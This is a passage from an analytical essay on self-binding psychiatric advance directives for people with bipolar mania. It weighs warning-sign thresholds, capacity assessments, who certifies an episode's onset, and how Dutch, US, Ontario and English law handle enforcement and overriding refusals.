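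With a rule of two signs, the chance of an alarm in a well week is one minus the chance of seeing no signs or exactly one:

1 − 0.95⁸ − (8 × 0.05 × 0.95⁷) = 0.057, or 5.7%

The same sum with 0.40 in place of 0.05, and 0.60 in place of 0.95, gives 89% for an onset week. That looks like a good test, since it catches nearly nine onset weeks in ten and gives a false alarm in only about one well week in seventeen. But there are 24 times as many well weeks as onset weeks. The share of alarms that are right is therefore

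(0.04 × 0.894) ÷ (0.04 × 0.894 + 0.96 × 0.057) = 0.39, or 39%

Over 1,000 weeks, of which 40 are onset weeks and 960 are well weeks, the rules compare like this:

| Signs required | Onset weeks caught | False alarms in well weeks | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 39 of 40 (98%) | 323 | 11% |
| Two | 36 of 40 (89%) | 55 | 39% |
| Three | 27 of 40 (68%) | 6 | 83% |

Under the two-sign rule, the person would have nearly three false alarms a year. If each led to six weeks of compulsion, as the Dutch directive allowed, she could spend more time in hospital because of her directive than because of her illness. A three-sign rule would reduce false alarms to about one every three and a half years, but it would miss nearly a third of the onset weeks.

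The three-sign rule can miss an episode in its first week and still catch it in the second. If each onset lasts two weeks and the signs vary independently from week to week, the rule will detect about 90% of episodes by the end of the second week. For someone whose episodes build slowly, the main drawback of requiring a third sign is therefore some delay, but that delay would be too risky for someone like Jamison.

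The assumption of independence probably makes both rules look more accurate than they are. Holidays, birthdays and new relationships can bring spending, late nights and high spirits together. If such an event produces at least three signs in one well week out of fifty, the share of correct alarms falls only from 39% to 33% under the two-sign rule, but from 83% to 53% under the three-sign rule. Choosing signs that rarely share an innocent cause may therefore help more than raising the number required. For example, a smell of urine and a sudden interest in giving dinners would be a better pair than dinners and presents.

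### Lost capacity

Unlike the other two criteria, lost capacity concerns the refusal itself. If P still has capacity, the directive does not take effect, even if he is talking very fast. So if the assessors judge capacity correctly, no competent person is hospitalised for buying presents.

Loss of capacity in mania is usually gradual, so it is hard to say when it happens, although P's remark that "you cross the bridge where you're no longer rational" suggests a definite point. Gergel and Owen add that a manic person's mood and opinions shift during the episode and can at times look coherent or even insightful, though they do not think this amounts to a return of capacity. An assessor who sees P for an hour may have trouble telling whether he still has capacity or lost it last week and only seems coherent at the time.

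Some critics doubt that capacity is the right criterion even when assessors can establish it. *Conceptions of decision-making capacity in psychiatry*, an interview study with Swedish psychiatrists, reports the argument that incapacity should not be a condition of compulsory treatment because people with apparently pathological or self-destructive wishes may pass the standard tests while they are a danger to themselves. P might explain accurately what the drugs do and what happened last time, and add that this time is different. He would fail only on appreciation, and only if the assessor took that claim as a sign of illness.

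A capacity trigger will protect P from most of the damage if he usually loses capacity before he lets strangers into the flat. If he loses it afterwards, the trigger will come about as late as a danger trigger would. His history might show which happens first, but only if someone had assessed him during the early weeks of previous episodes, and clinicians tended to step in long after that.

### Using the signs to prompt a capacity assessment

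Gergel and Owen propose combining warning signs with an assessment of capacity. The signs trigger the assessment, and its result determines whether anyone may act.

1. While P is well, a clinician establishes that he has the capacity to plan his future care, that nobody is pressing him, and that he is requesting treatment which a suitable clinician recommends in the light of his earlier episodes.
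2. P lists behaviours that firmly indicate the start of a harmful episode. He can also say how many of them must appear.
3. When they appear, the clinical team treats them as likely signs of an episode and offers him the treatment in the directive.
4. If he refuses, or behaves in such a way that the treatment does not happen, assessors examine his capacity at once.
5. In doing so they must use the behaviours and the information in the directive.
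6. If they find that he lacks capacity, he goes into hospital and receives the treatment he approved, unless new clinical information justifies a change. A tribunal or court oversees this in the usual way and also checks that the hospital is respecting the directive.
7. If he has capacity, he may refuse, and he may revise or revoke the directive.

The directive may also suggest how long treatment should last and which behaviours would show that P has regained capacity. These suggestions should influence the clinicians and the tribunal without binding them. Gergel and Owen also want some form of accountability when staff fail to invoke or follow a directive.

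The third step may prevent some compulsion. Gergel and Owen suggest that early in an episode, a person may still see the point of accepting treatment because they remember asking for it.

The fifth step is the most original and the most open to question. Gergel and Owen think an ordinary assessment pays too much attention to what the person says and does on the day. Someone in early mania may have opinions and plans that are quite consistent with each other but don't fit how he has thought and lived for years. The directive lets assessors compare his current state with an account he wrote himself when he could judge. So P's sudden indifference to his children or his belongings would count as evidence, even if he defended it fluently.

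In the invented example, a second test of this kind makes a large difference. Suppose we keep the two-sign rule, and the assessors find lost capacity in 90% of the onset weeks that reach them and, mistakenly, in 10% of the well weeks. Then 32 of the 36 true alarms go forward, along with only five or six of the 55 false ones. The combined procedure catches 80% of onset weeks, and 85% of its findings are right, both better than under the three-sign rule. The other 50 or so false alarms each lead to an interview, which is unpleasant but far better than six weeks on a ward.

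That result depends on two assumptions, one of which is that people have usually lost capacity by the time the signs appear. If the assessors find it lost in only half of the onset weeks they see, the procedure catches 45% of onset weeks, and 76% of its findings are right. The assessors need not have made a mistake, since many of the people they leave alone may still be competent. But those people will soon have an episode, and the directive gives them no added protection.

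The other assumption is that the assessment adds information beyond the warning signs. A second test removes false alarms only if it does not repeat the first test's errors, but the fifth step requires assessors to consider the same signs that raised the alarm. If this makes them more suspicious, so that they wrongly find lost capacity in 40% of the well weeks instead of 10%, then 22 false alarms go forward and only 59% of the findings are right. Gergel and Owen's model needs assessors to use the directive to understand what P normally values, then look for evidence beyond the listed signs, such as whether he can say why he is refusing and whether his reasons take account of what happened last time.

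Gergel and Owen say that a directive would tailor the threshold for finding lost capacity more closely to bipolar disorder and to the person's own account of it. This raises a question of fairness, because P might fail an assessment that another man would pass with identical answers. The difference is defensible if the directive only adds evidence about P, as a medical history does. It would be harder to defend if assessors came to require less evidence of lost capacity when a person has a directive, because people with directives would then have given up some of the protection that the capacity test was supposed to provide.

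### How well assessors judge capacity

Two studies of hospital patients with mania reached very different figures for how many lacked capacity. The 97% that Gergel and Owen quote comes from a 2008 study by Gareth Owen and others. According to the summary in NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research, it covered 338 consecutive adult patients on three London wards. The researchers assessed them within eight days of admission, half of them within two days, using a clinical interview or the MacArthur Competence Assessment Tool for Treatment. The MacArthur tool is a structured interview in which the assessor explains the person's illness and the treatment options, then rates how well the person understands, appreciates and reasons about them and expresses a choice. Overall, 60% of the patients lacked capacity.

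Few of the patients had mania. *Mental capacity, diagnosis and insight in psychiatric in-patients* (Owen, David and colleagues, 2009) gives more detail on the same admissions, of whom 36 had a manic episode. The researcher interviewed 23 of these with the MacArthur tool and judged that 22 lacked capacity. Across all diagnoses, the people who missed the interview were more likely to be refusing treatment, so the study provides the least evidence about the kind of patient for whom a directive matters most.

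In *Capacity to consent to treatment in patients with acute mania*, Beckett and Chaplin (2006) interviewed 50 inpatients with mania and judged that 19 of them (38%) could decide about their drug treatment. Detained patients (14 of 33) had capacity about as often as voluntary patients (5 of 17).

Several differences between the studies could explain the gap. Beckett and Chaplin did not use the MacArthur tool. Patients had to give informed consent to take part, and the researchers returned to those who could not once they had improved, which must have raised the proportion with capacity. They also dropped the separate test of appreciation, which is whether patients believe that the information applies to them, although a question about this remained under understanding. Failure of appreciation is the typical impairment in mania, so testing it less thoroughly would let more people pass. The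 97% is probably closer to the truth for people who have just arrived on a ward, but the lower figure is a reason not to infer lost capacity from a diagnosis of mania.

The evidence on agreement between assessors is better. Gergel and Owen rely on an earlier study at the Maudsley Hospital, where Owen and colleagues also worked. Two interviewers separately saw the same 55 newly admitted patients, up to a week apart, and reached the same conclusion about capacity in 91% of cases. Kappa, which measures agreement after allowing for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.82. Agreement with the staff treating the patients was lower, at 0.51.

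One result from that study supports Gergel and Owen's fifth step. A panel of four senior clinicians also judged capacity from transcripts of the interviews. With the transcripts alone, their average agreement with the interviewer was 0.60. When the researchers added about 200 words on why the patient had come in, their psychiatric history and the risks, it rose to 0.84. A directive would supply background of this kind and more. Some of the improvement may have come from practice, since the panel read the second set of transcripts after finishing the first. People who have read the same summary may also agree because it has misled them all in the same way, and there is no independent standard for capacity to check their judgments against.

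Some panel members thought a brief moment of insight showed that a patient could appreciate his situation, while others took any marked fluctuation as a sign of impairment. The panel also suspected a bias towards finding capacity in patients who agreed to treatment. A person assessed under a directive will always have refused treatment, so such a bias would always work against him.

Hardly any of this evidence concerns the beginning of an episode. Everyone in these studies was already in hospital, and only seven of the 55 patients in the agreement study had bipolar disorder. Beckett and Chaplin required a score of at least 20 on a standard scale of manic symptoms and left out 14 people who were not manic enough. Those 14 may well have been the patients most like P in his first week. Among the patients who were included, those with milder symptoms were more likely to have kept their capacity.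 *Factors Associated With Insight Toward Illness in Patients With Bipolar Disorder* similarly reports that people with less severe manic symptoms had more insight into their illness. So capacity is probably more common at onset than on the ward, perhaps much more common, but it is probably also harder to judge at onset.

Owen and colleagues' study of insight could not show how to recognise a manic person who is still able to decide, because it included only one such patient. Among its patients with bipolar disorder, a score for insight separated those with capacity from those without it almost perfectly, with an area under the curve of 0.99 (1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means chance). But only six of these patients had capacity, and five of the six were in a depressive episode, so the score may mainly have distinguished depressed patients from manic ones.

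Hospitals may also have little practice in assessing capacity. *Assessments of mental capacity in psychiatric inpatients*, a study of past hospital records, found a documented capacity assessment for only 11.8% of admissions with bipolar disorder. Many wards therefore probably do not routinely record such assessments, which a directive might require immediately. Assessors found capacity lacking in 69% of the 232 assessed admissions, but clinicians presumably assess capacity when they already doubt it, so this figure is not a reliable estimate for bipolar patients in general.

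### The UN committee's case against any capacity test

The United Nations committee that interprets the Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities would not use capacity assessments at all. In its *General comment No. 1* (2014), the committee supports advance planning and holds that everyone should have the chance to do it. But it holds that the person should decide, and state in the directive, when it comes into force and when it ceases to have effect, and that this "should not be based on an assessment that the person lacks mental capacity".

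Like Gergel and Owen, the committee separates decision-making skills from legal capacity, which in its view includes exercising rights as well as holding them. It holds that everyone has legal capacity and that a real or perceived shortfall in skills can never justify taking it away. It objects that authorities apply tests of whether someone can understand and weigh information in a way that discriminates against people with disabilities, and that these tests rest on the assumption that "the inner-workings of the human mind" can be assessed accurately.

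The second complaint has some force against a capacity trigger at the onset of mania, because there is little evidence that anyone can tell when capacity is lost. Warning signs are easier to observe, though they don't avoid the problem entirely. Two people can agree that P is talking fast, but to call him grandiose they have to judge whether his opinion of himself is inflated.

*Mental health law and the UN Convention on the rights of persons* responds to the discrimination objection by proposing impaired decision-making as a disability-neutral criterion, to be considered only after attempts to support the person in deciding have failed. Compulsion would still need a further justification, based on the person's own perspective. The paper suggests that very few people would accept that the state must never protect someone who is clearly unable to make a crucial treatment decision. Norway's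 health ministry went further, arguing that a capacity criterion would improve compliance with the Convention. *Impact of introducing capacity-based mental health legislation*, which studied the Norwegian reform, reports that argument but finds that the law still falls short of the committee's principle.

In *Psychiatric Advance Directives Under the Convention on the Rights of Persons*, Scholten, Gieselmann and colleagues (2019) object that, on the committee's reading, directives have no effect in the situations where they could be most useful.

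P could follow the committee's advice and write that his directive takes effect when three of his signs appear. But the committee also says that others must respect a person's decisions at all times, including in a crisis, and it wants states to abolish laws that permit forced treatment. Once the third sign appeared, the directive would be in force, but P could still refuse everything in it. This would prevent anyone from detaining him by mistake, but it would also rule out the detention he has been asking for in the first week of mania.

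Another difficulty with the committee's rule is that it requires the person to choose when her directive takes effect but doesn't let her make a finding of incapacity a condition. Someone who has thought about false alarms might want to write that the warning signs alone are not enough, and that no one may intervene unless an assessor also finds that she can't make the decision. The capacity test would then protect her from intervention if the signs she listed appeared while she could still decide for herself.

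## Who certifies that the state has arrived

Whichever criterion a directive uses, someone has to judge whether it has been met. P can write that three of his signs are enough, or that an assessor must also find him unable to decide, but once he is manic he will probably dispute that judgment. The people who could make it differ mainly in how well they know him and how much they stand to gain or lose, and those who know him best usually have the most at stake.

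### What the possible certifiers know and what may bias them

The treating clinician knows P's history, may have helped him write the directive and can often see him the same day, but also has to find him a bed. Scholten, Efkemann and colleagues (2023), in *Opportunities and challenges of self-binding directives*, compared studies from three countries and reported that in 2021 Germany had 1.30 psychiatric beds per 1,000 inhabitants, the Netherlands 0.79 and the UK 0.34. They note that an early admission under a directive may take a bed from somebody in greater need. A clinician with one bed left may therefore be tempted to conclude that P is just in a good mood and that the directive does not yet apply.

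Clinicians can also err by applying a directive too readily. In the German study by Potthoff and colleagues, a researcher worried that doctors would treat a directive as "carte blanche" and give the treatment it describes without asking whether the patient needs it this time. A court or a second doctor can correct that mistake, because P is in hospital and complaining. But a decision to do nothing leaves no file to review, so the Dutch sister whose warning staff dismissed had no quick way to challenge them.

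An uninvolved doctor has no relationship with P to protect and no earlier opinion to defend. But if she works for the same hospital, its shortage of beds affects her too. She has also never seen P when he is well, so he may mislead her by being charming for an hour. Assessors who have some background on a patient agree well with each other about capacity, at least on hospital wards, so the directive can help by giving her some of the background she lacks. How fast she can act depends on when someone finds her and, in P's case, on whether he has already gone travelling. A judge can correct her, but will rely largely on her report.

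Relatives and friends usually notice first. In the German study, users, relatives and professionals thought that relatives and treating clinicians usually know a person's early signs, and did not share the researchers' fear that families and professionals would misread them. Colleagues may notice too. One German user recalled that colleagues had tried to arrange a guardian so that the user could go into hospital. The attempt failed, and the user said, "I really destroyed a lot of things".

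A relative's interests can lead them to certify the state too early or too late. An exhausted wife may want a rest and a son may be worried about his inheritance, while a daughter who knows that P will be furious with her may wait too long. A telephone call takes minutes, and a clinician can easily correct a mistaken relative, perhaps too easily.

A judge has no stake in P's hospital bed, money or quarrels, can hear him in person, and can refuse to certify even when everyone else says the state has arrived. But the judge has never met P before the hearing, depends on what the psychiatrists have written, and is usually slower than any other certifier. A higher court can correct the ruling, though probably not before the episode is over. A judge also can't act on a real episode that nobody reported.

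P knows things that nobody else does, such as how fast his thoughts are running, but the early stage of an episode is hard to judge from the inside. One Dutch service user whom van Melle and colleagues interviewed had written a directive that tolerates "a bit of excitement", and found it difficult to say where that ends and hypomania, a milder form of mania, begins. By the time P is manic, he no longer feels ill. Nobody has to overrule him if he says an episode is starting and asks for help, but if he denies it, his denial cannot settle the matter, or the directive would never take effect. He can still choose his certifiers in advance and later contest their finding.

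Phones and wristbands can record sleep and movement every night, even when the person is alone. In *Digital phenotyping in bipolar disorder* (2025), Jessica Lipschitz and colleagues used nine months of Fitbit data from 54 people with the disorder to predict their answers to regular mood questionnaires. The predictions were right about 89% of the time for manic symptoms.

That figure means little on its own because episodes are rare. If onset weeks make up 4% of all weeks, as in the earlier example, a wristband that never gave a warning would be right 96% of the time. The questionnaires also depend on people noticing their own symptoms, which P cannot do when he is manic.

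A wristband also cannot establish whether P can weigh a decision about treatment. Its readings are not affected by a grudge against him, but the company that sells it gains if hospitals rely on it, and whoever sets the alarm level decides how many false alarms he has to put up with. A warning could arrive within hours, and a clinician could check it by phoning him, but he can take the wristband off. He is also poorly suited to a device that sends data to his doctors, because in an earlier episode he believed that the hospital was monitoring him through a device in his head.

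### Separating the alarm from the confirmation

No candidate is good at everything, so there is a case for having one person report that the state has arrived and another confirm it. The first needs to be close to the patient and ready to speak up on thin evidence, while the second needs some distance and a readiness to say no. Someone who does both will tend to go on seeing what they have already reported, and any private interest they have will affect both the report and its confirmation.

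If someone else checks the alarm, a mistaken alarm also does P less harm, because it leads to an unwelcome interview rather than the weeks on a ward that follow a mistaken confirmation. Relatives can therefore call early without much risk to him. One German professional imagined a relative producing the directive in the middle of a family quarrel. With a separate check, this would at most bring a doctor to see P.

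Requiring a second person to certify the state only works if that person assesses the patient independently. A psychiatrist who agrees after reading the first clinician's letter is mostly relying on that clinician's judgment.

Every further check also takes time, during which P gets worse, and it can block a genuine alarm. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each checker takes two days and independently passes on 90% of genuine alarms and 20% of false ones. Two checks would take four days and let through 81% of genuine alarms and 4% of false ones. Under the Dutch draft Evaluation Act, five people judge the case in turn. At these rates, five checks would take ten days and let through 59% of genuine alarms and almost no false ones.

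In the earlier example, the two-sign rule produced 36 genuine alarms and 55 false ones over 1,000 weeks. Going from two checks to five would prevent about two wrongful admissions in that time, but also about eight that the person had asked for. Some people would accept that, but someone who wrote a directive to get early treatment probably would not. Real checkers read the same papers, so the later ones would probably stop fewer alarms of either kind than estimated here, while taking just as long.

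Actual Dutch delays can be longer than ten days, and Scholten and colleagues report that the whole procedure for treatment under a directive can take more than four weeks. In the episode imagined earlier, P had lost his furniture by the fifth week. *Autonomy and compulsory care in the Netherlands* concludes more generally that the rules in the Wvggz meant to enhance patients' autonomy also make the process more complex and bureaucratic for them.

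To save time without giving up the second opinion, the psychiatrist can examine P while the court arranges a hearing. Alternatively, staff can act first and have someone confirm the decision afterwards, as Dutch law already allows in emergencies. The Ministry of Health, Welfare and Sport's *You have had a crisis measure imposed* tells patients that the mayor needs several hours to gather the information for a decision, and that staff may give compulsory care before then if they think the crisis requires it. Danger justifies acting first in an emergency, but it cannot justify doing so under a directive meant to take effect before there is any danger.

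### A judge's decision within 24 hours

In 2021 Matthé Scholten, Laura van Melle and Guy Widdershoven proposed a special route for directives in Dutch law. Van Melle and colleagues put it forward again after their interviews. It has three steps:

1. The patient's person of trust, who would usually be a relative or friend, and the treating psychiatrist jointly ask for the directive to take effect.
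2. A judge hears the patient.
3. The judge grants or refuses compulsory care within 24 hours.

They argue that the procedure should take less time than people take, on average, to decompensate. That is a modest target, because a procedure just under the average would still be too slow for many patients. But they also say the need to activate a directive can arise within a couple of days, so 24 hours would leave some margin.

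The proposal combines a person of trust who knows P at home, a psychiatrist who knows his illness, and a judge who has no stake in the case. But only the judge is new to the case, and he or she has one day to question two people who already agree. Participants in the German study wanted more people involved. "I would want several doctors, not one doctor alone," one user said. They suggested that the treating psychiatrist and an independent one should both assess capacity, and that two professionals and someone close to the patient should assess the warning signs. Assembling all of them in a day would be hard. An independent psychiatrist who saw P within the same 24 hours and reported directly to the judge would provide most of the same protection.

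Requiring the psychiatrist and the person of trust to apply jointly gives each a veto. This helps against a vindictive relative or an overzealous psychiatrist, but it would not have helped the Dutch sister, because staff who had seen the patient the day before and noticed nothing wrong would have refused to sign. The proposal could let the person of trust apply alone when the psychiatrist has refused. Judges would then see more weak applications, and would have to rule on them without a psychiatrist's support or quickly find a psychiatrist.

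Gergel and Owen doubt that relatives should have any formal role in writing a directive or sanctioning its enforcement. They argue that relatives may put pressure on the patient, can lack clinical understanding, and are outside the systems that hold clinicians to account. They add that in mania the patient's thoughts and feelings may be fixed on the relative, so a formal role could put extreme strain on a relationship that is otherwise free of coercion.

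The joint request deals with the first two reasons fairly well, since the psychiatrist has to agree and the judge has to approve. The third is harder to answer. P would find his daughter's signature on the request that put him in hospital while he believes everybody else has misdiagnosed him. He may understand when he recovers, but she would have to cope for weeks before then.

But relatives already carry much of this burden. A family member in the German study said relatives were "relatively helpless" and would welcome an official arrangement, because then they would know what they could do. Focus group participants thought a directive would spare families from deciding on the patient's behalf. P's family currently watches an episode develop, reports it and sees nothing happen, which must also strain their relationship with him.

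The three-country comparison, which Gergel and Owen co-wrote, gives the person of trust the tasks of detecting early signs, assessing whether the circumstances in the directive are present, and initiating admission and treatment. This is compatible with Gergel and Owen's doubts if initiating means requesting admission and treatment while somebody else decides. It is harder to reconcile with those doubts if a relative's assessment counts as a finding that the circumstances are present. It is probably safest to let P choose the person of trust. He could name his brother instead of his daughter, a friend who lives elsewhere, or nobody.

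In 2023 a group of experts from Germany, the Netherlands and the UK published recommendations based on a systematic review, the stakeholder studies and several rounds of discussion. Scholten, in *Empfehlungen für die Implementierung von Odysseus-Verfügungen aus einer internationalen Perspektive*, lists three conditions for carrying out a directive:

- the circumstances described in the directive have occurred;
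- the person lacks decision-making capacity;
- a judge has authorised the measures.

The experts agree with Gergel and Owen on capacity and with Dutch law on the judge's role. They want each directive to include contact details for the persons of trust, and would let people add their own indicators of lost capacity. Their scheme would suit P only if the courts were quick. In the first week he may still be well enough to argue his case, and a slow court would leave him at home until it ruled against him.

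According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Psychiatric advance directives have more advantages than disadvantages*, the experts also recommend that the patient, a family member and the doctor meet after the crisis to discuss whether the treatment followed the patient's wishes, and change the directive if necessary. P can then correct the certifiers as well as the treatment. For example, if "talking about philosophical questions" caused a false alarm, he can take it off the list.

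The evidence here is mostly opinion. Potthoff and colleagues spoke to six users, six relatives, five professionals and five researchers, in a country with no specific law on self-binding directives. German law does make advance directives binding, including advance consent, but treatment against a patient's present wishes must still meet the ordinary statutory criteria. The participants were therefore judging an arrangement that none of them had seen in use. Their fears show what could go wrong, and the comparison found much the same concerns in all three countries. But none of these studies measured how often a relative, a psychiatrist or a judge correctly decides whether the state has arrived.

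### How other legal systems divide the task

Washington State relies mainly on clinicians to decide whether a person is incapacitated. Thomson Reuters' *Washington mental health advance directive* (2015), a standard form, warns signers that they cannot revoke the directive once they have been found incapacitated, unless they chose when signing to keep that right. The finding can come from a court, from two health care providers, or from one mental health professional and one provider. Washington State Legislature's *Chapter 71.32 RCW* (2023) lists among the reasons for the state's directive law that early treatment may stop people from becoming so ill that they need involuntary treatment.

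Justia's 2018 text of *Determination of capacity* gives the assessors 48 hours from the request. Until they finish, nobody may treat the person without consent unless another law allows it. If the person refuses admission, Washington State Legislature's *Refusal of admission to inpatient treatment* requires a doctor, physician assistant or psychiatric nurse practitioner on the admitting hospital's staff to evaluate them first. The law limits the stay to fourteen days, and the patient can ask a court for release. One certifier works for the hospital, which is an obvious weakness because the hospital may have empty beds to fill or too few beds.

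By default, Virginia's Health Care Decisions Act bars treatment under a directive if the patient protests. The exception requires a directive that expressly allows an agent, someone the patient has appointed to make decisions for them, to decide over a later protest. When the patient signed, a physician or clinical psychologist must also have attested that the patient was capable and understood what this permission meant. In the crisis, the attending physician and a second examiner, who normally takes no other part in the treatment, must both find the patient incapable of deciding. The agent can then consent to psychiatric admission for up to ten days.

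Ontario gives the relative or friend even more power. Section 50 of the *Substitute Decisions Act, 1992* lets people add special provisions to a power of attorney for personal care. They can authorise the attorney, who need not be a lawyer, to use reasonable force to have their capacity assessed, and then to take them to hospital and keep them there for treatment. They can also waive the right to have a tribunal review a finding of incapacity. Within thirty days of signing, an assessor must confirm that they were capable of agreeing to these provisions.

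Ontario's law stops someone like P from avoiding a finding of incapacity by not turning up for the assessment. But it also lets his brother use force on him before anyone has found that he cannot decide. Gergel and Owen's worry about family relationships applies most strongly here.

England and Wales have no comparable law, but the three-country comparison describes how P could use existing law. He could write a document under the Mental Capacity Act asking to be assessed under the Mental Health Act as soon as particular symptoms appear and he has probably lost capacity. Two doctors and a specialist social worker would still have to agree that he needs to be in hospital. His document would inform their decision but not determine it.

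The advance choice documents in the 2025 Act would give such requests a more regular place, though probably not before 2027. Some services have started early. *Implementing Advance Choice Documents as Part of Routine Mental Health Care* (Namasaba, Mohan and colleagues, 2026) describes how the South London and Maudsley NHS trust recruited independent senior professionals to lead the writing, use and review of the documents. This may make it more likely that someone notices a document exists. The paper cites systematic reviews in which such documents reduced detention rates by up to 25%. That is good for most patients, but P wants the authorities to detain him sooner, and a fall in detentions does not show whether they would.

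| | Who can start the process | Whose finding activates the directive | Does a judge or tribunal decide first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Mainly clinicians; relatives through the municipality | A judge | Yes, except in emergencies |
| Washington State | The person, their agent or a clinician | Two professionals, or a court | Only if the person or agent asks for a court |
| Virginia | The agent or a clinician | Two examiners, followed by the agent's consent | No |
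| Ontario | The attorney | The clinician or assessor who judges capacity | No |
| England and Wales (no self-binding law) | Relatives or clinicians can ask for an assessment | Two doctors and a specialist social worker | No, but a tribunal can review the detention |

Only the Netherlands normally requires a judge's decision before compulsion begins. The two American states allow faster admission, but for a shorter time, so a mistaken finding can keep the patient in hospital under the directive for at most ten or fourteen days. That seems a reasonable trade-off for P, who wants a quick response and whose doctors could apply for a longer stay under ordinary law if he needed one. It would be less attractive to someone who mainly fears a mistaken admission.

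### When clinicians do not follow a directive

A certifier also has to be willing to act. Directives in the United States usually take effect when a clinician records that the patient lacks capacity. If no clinician does so, the directive goes unused, and the patient is in a poor position to insist. *Implementing Psychiatric Advance Directives* (Swartz, Swanson and colleagues, 2021) refers to a "neglected right to be deemed incapable", which is the right P needs. It also divides the obstacles into those on the "transmitter" side, where people write directives, and those on the "receiver" side, where services are supposed to find and use them.

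Most of the American evidence on non-enforcement concerns ordinary directives, especially refusals of treatment. One survey gave 164 psychiatrists a hypothetical case in which a patient, while competent, had made a valid directive refusing hospital admission and medication. About 47% said they would not follow it. Psychiatrists who worked in hospital emergency departments were more likely to say this, as were those who worried about violence, patients' lack of insight or their own legal position. Psychiatrists may act differently in real cases, but the figure is not obviously too high, because these respondents had no bed shortage or angry family to deal with.

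The law often lets doctors decide whether to follow a directive. According to *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia*, American federal rules from 2006 require participating hospitals to comply with directives, but very broad exceptions limit their use. Most states let doctors depart from a directive that does not fit what they regard as standard practice in the community, according to a Crisis Now interview with the sociologist Jeffrey Swanson. Roa Contreras, Miner and colleagues (2025), in *Psychiatric Advance Directives*, found that enforceability varies a good deal between states and countries, and that a psychiatrist may have no duty to try the medication a patient has asked for.

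These findings do not carry over directly to self-binding directives, because disregarding a refusal means treating the patient, while disregarding P's directive means not treating him. Once P was seriously ill, worries about violence and lack of insight would push a psychiatrist towards carrying out his directive. In the first week, when P is merely talking fast and planning a journey, those worries would be weaker, and a psychiatrist who feared legal trouble might think it safer to leave him alone. Psychiatrists are therefore most likely to disregard the directive at the stage for which P wrote it.

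Requiring clinicians to give reasons might help. Swiss doctors must record why they have not followed a valid directive, according to *Differential treatment of individuals with mental health conditions in high-consequence decision-making*. If the same rule applied whenever a person of trust reported that the listed signs had appeared, a clinician who decided to wait would have to record which signs they had looked for and what they had found. The family could take that record to a second doctor or a judge the same day, without waiting for P to get worse.

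## Overruling a refusal made without capacity

Suppose the certifier is right. P is manic, he can no longer weigh a decision about treatment, and he is refusing the admission he asked for while well. This is the override question in its easier form, because acting on the directive would not set aside a competent refusal. The usual argument for acting relies on precedent autonomy and has four premises:

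1. P had capacity when he made the directive, knew what he was agreeing to and agreed to it freely.
2. The directive covers the situation he is in now.
3. P lacks capacity for this decision, so his refusal is not a competent one.
4. A choice that a person made with capacity outranks a conflicting choice that the same person makes later without it.

If all four are true, others may admit and treat P as the directive describes, although he objects.

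*Self-binding directives in psychiatric practice* (Stephenson, Gieselmann and colleagues, 2023) collects the reasons that 50 academic articles give for and against such directives. Autonomy is the most common reason on both sides, with 38 articles mentioning that directives promote it and 26 that they diminish it. The reviewers suggest that the two sides may mean different things by autonomy. Overruling P reduces his freedom to do what he wants today, but it supports his long-term plans and considered judgments.

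Most of the other objections that concern the override question fit under one of the premises:

| Premise | Objection | Articles that mention it (of 50) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Others may put undue influence on the person | 17 |
| 1 | The consent is not valid | 3 |
| 1 and 3 | Capacity is hard to assess, when drafting or in a crisis | 18 |
| 2 | Nobody can foresee every feature of a future crisis | 4 |
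| 2 | The directive may go out of date | 1 |
| 4 | Past wishes have no clear priority over present ones | 15 |
| 4 | It is unclear which wishes are the person's authentic ones | 3 |

The review lists undue influence under two headings, one with 13 articles and the other with 10. Six articles appear under both, so 17 raise it in some form. These counts show which objections recur, but not which are sound, because the reviewers included every reason an article mentioned, whether or not its author accepted it. Only seven of the articles had any empirical evidence.

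### Whether the person agreed freely and knew enough

P would write his directive with a psychiatrist who might have to detain him a month later. Even if the psychiatrist never threatens him, both know what can happen when they disagree, and P may agree to things to seem cooperative. His relatives can press him too. Stephenson and colleagues also mention internal pressure, where someone commits to treatment because they have absorbed the stigma of mental illness.

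Gergel and Owen reply that the law already lets others detain patients on grounds of risk, and that planning with a familiar clinician may give patients more power than they have now. They want the initiative to come mainly from the patient. They also think it is wrong to deny everyone a directive because some people might be pressured.

This is a fair answer to anyone who wants to ban directives, but it does not show that P signed freely. If he signed under pressure, he has lost some legal protection, because others can now detain him earlier than the ordinary law allows. It would help if someone from outside the treating team saw him alone and asked why he was signing.

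People with bipolar disorder seem less worried about this than academics are. In the UK survey by Gergel and colleagues, which had at least 565 respondents, only 12 responses (about 2%) mentioned either undue influence or the risk that a directive might hamper clinical judgment. A third of the articles in the review raised these concerns. But the UK had no binding directives, so few respondents can have had a doctor or relative urge them to sign one.

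Another objection is that the person may not have known enough when signing the directive. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin discusses Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease who seems happy, and supposes that she had signed a directive against prolonging her life with dementia. Rebecca Dresser, one of the early critics of self-binding, objected that Margo could not have known how good her life with dementia would be, so following her directive would not respect her autonomy. *Personhood, Critical Interests, and the Moral Imperative of Advance Directives* answers that people make decisions all the time without knowing the outcome.

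That answer is incomplete, because someone who takes a job without knowing what it is like can usually leave it. But Dresser's objection hardly applies to P, who has been in hospital about twenty times and has experienced both mania and compulsory treatment. Gergel and Owen argue that such consent may be better informed than many other treatment decisions. The objection is stronger against a directive from someone who has had only one episode.

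### Whether the directive still applies

The objection that consent expires can mean two things. One is that the document is too old. P may have changed his mind in the three years since he signed it, or developed a condition that makes the drug he chose unsafe.

A Dutch study of euthanasia directives shows how courts and committees treat old directives. Mevis, Bakker and colleagues (2014), in *Written directive of decisionally incompetent patients*, examined rulings on euthanasia for people who had requested it in writing and could no longer confirm the request. They conclude that such a directive is not a "vault-document" like a will, and that patients should keep it up to date and preferably discuss it with the doctor. In one case, a review committee found that the doctor had not met the legal criteria because the directive was old and nobody had updated it, although the law sets no time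 limit.

The same reasoning supports the yearly renewal that the Netherlands once required for self-binding directives. If P renews his directive after each episode, it is hard to argue that he has abandoned it without saying so.

The other meaning is that consent lasts only as long as the person goes on consenting. A patient who signs a consent form for an operation on Monday can still refuse it on Tuesday. The lawyer who advised against treating J.S. may have thought of consent in this way. On this view, P's consent ends when he says no, even if he signed the document the day before. But a patient who changes his mind about an operation normally has capacity, and renewing the document more often would not settle whether P can withdraw his consent without capacity.

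### How much capacity the person must have lost

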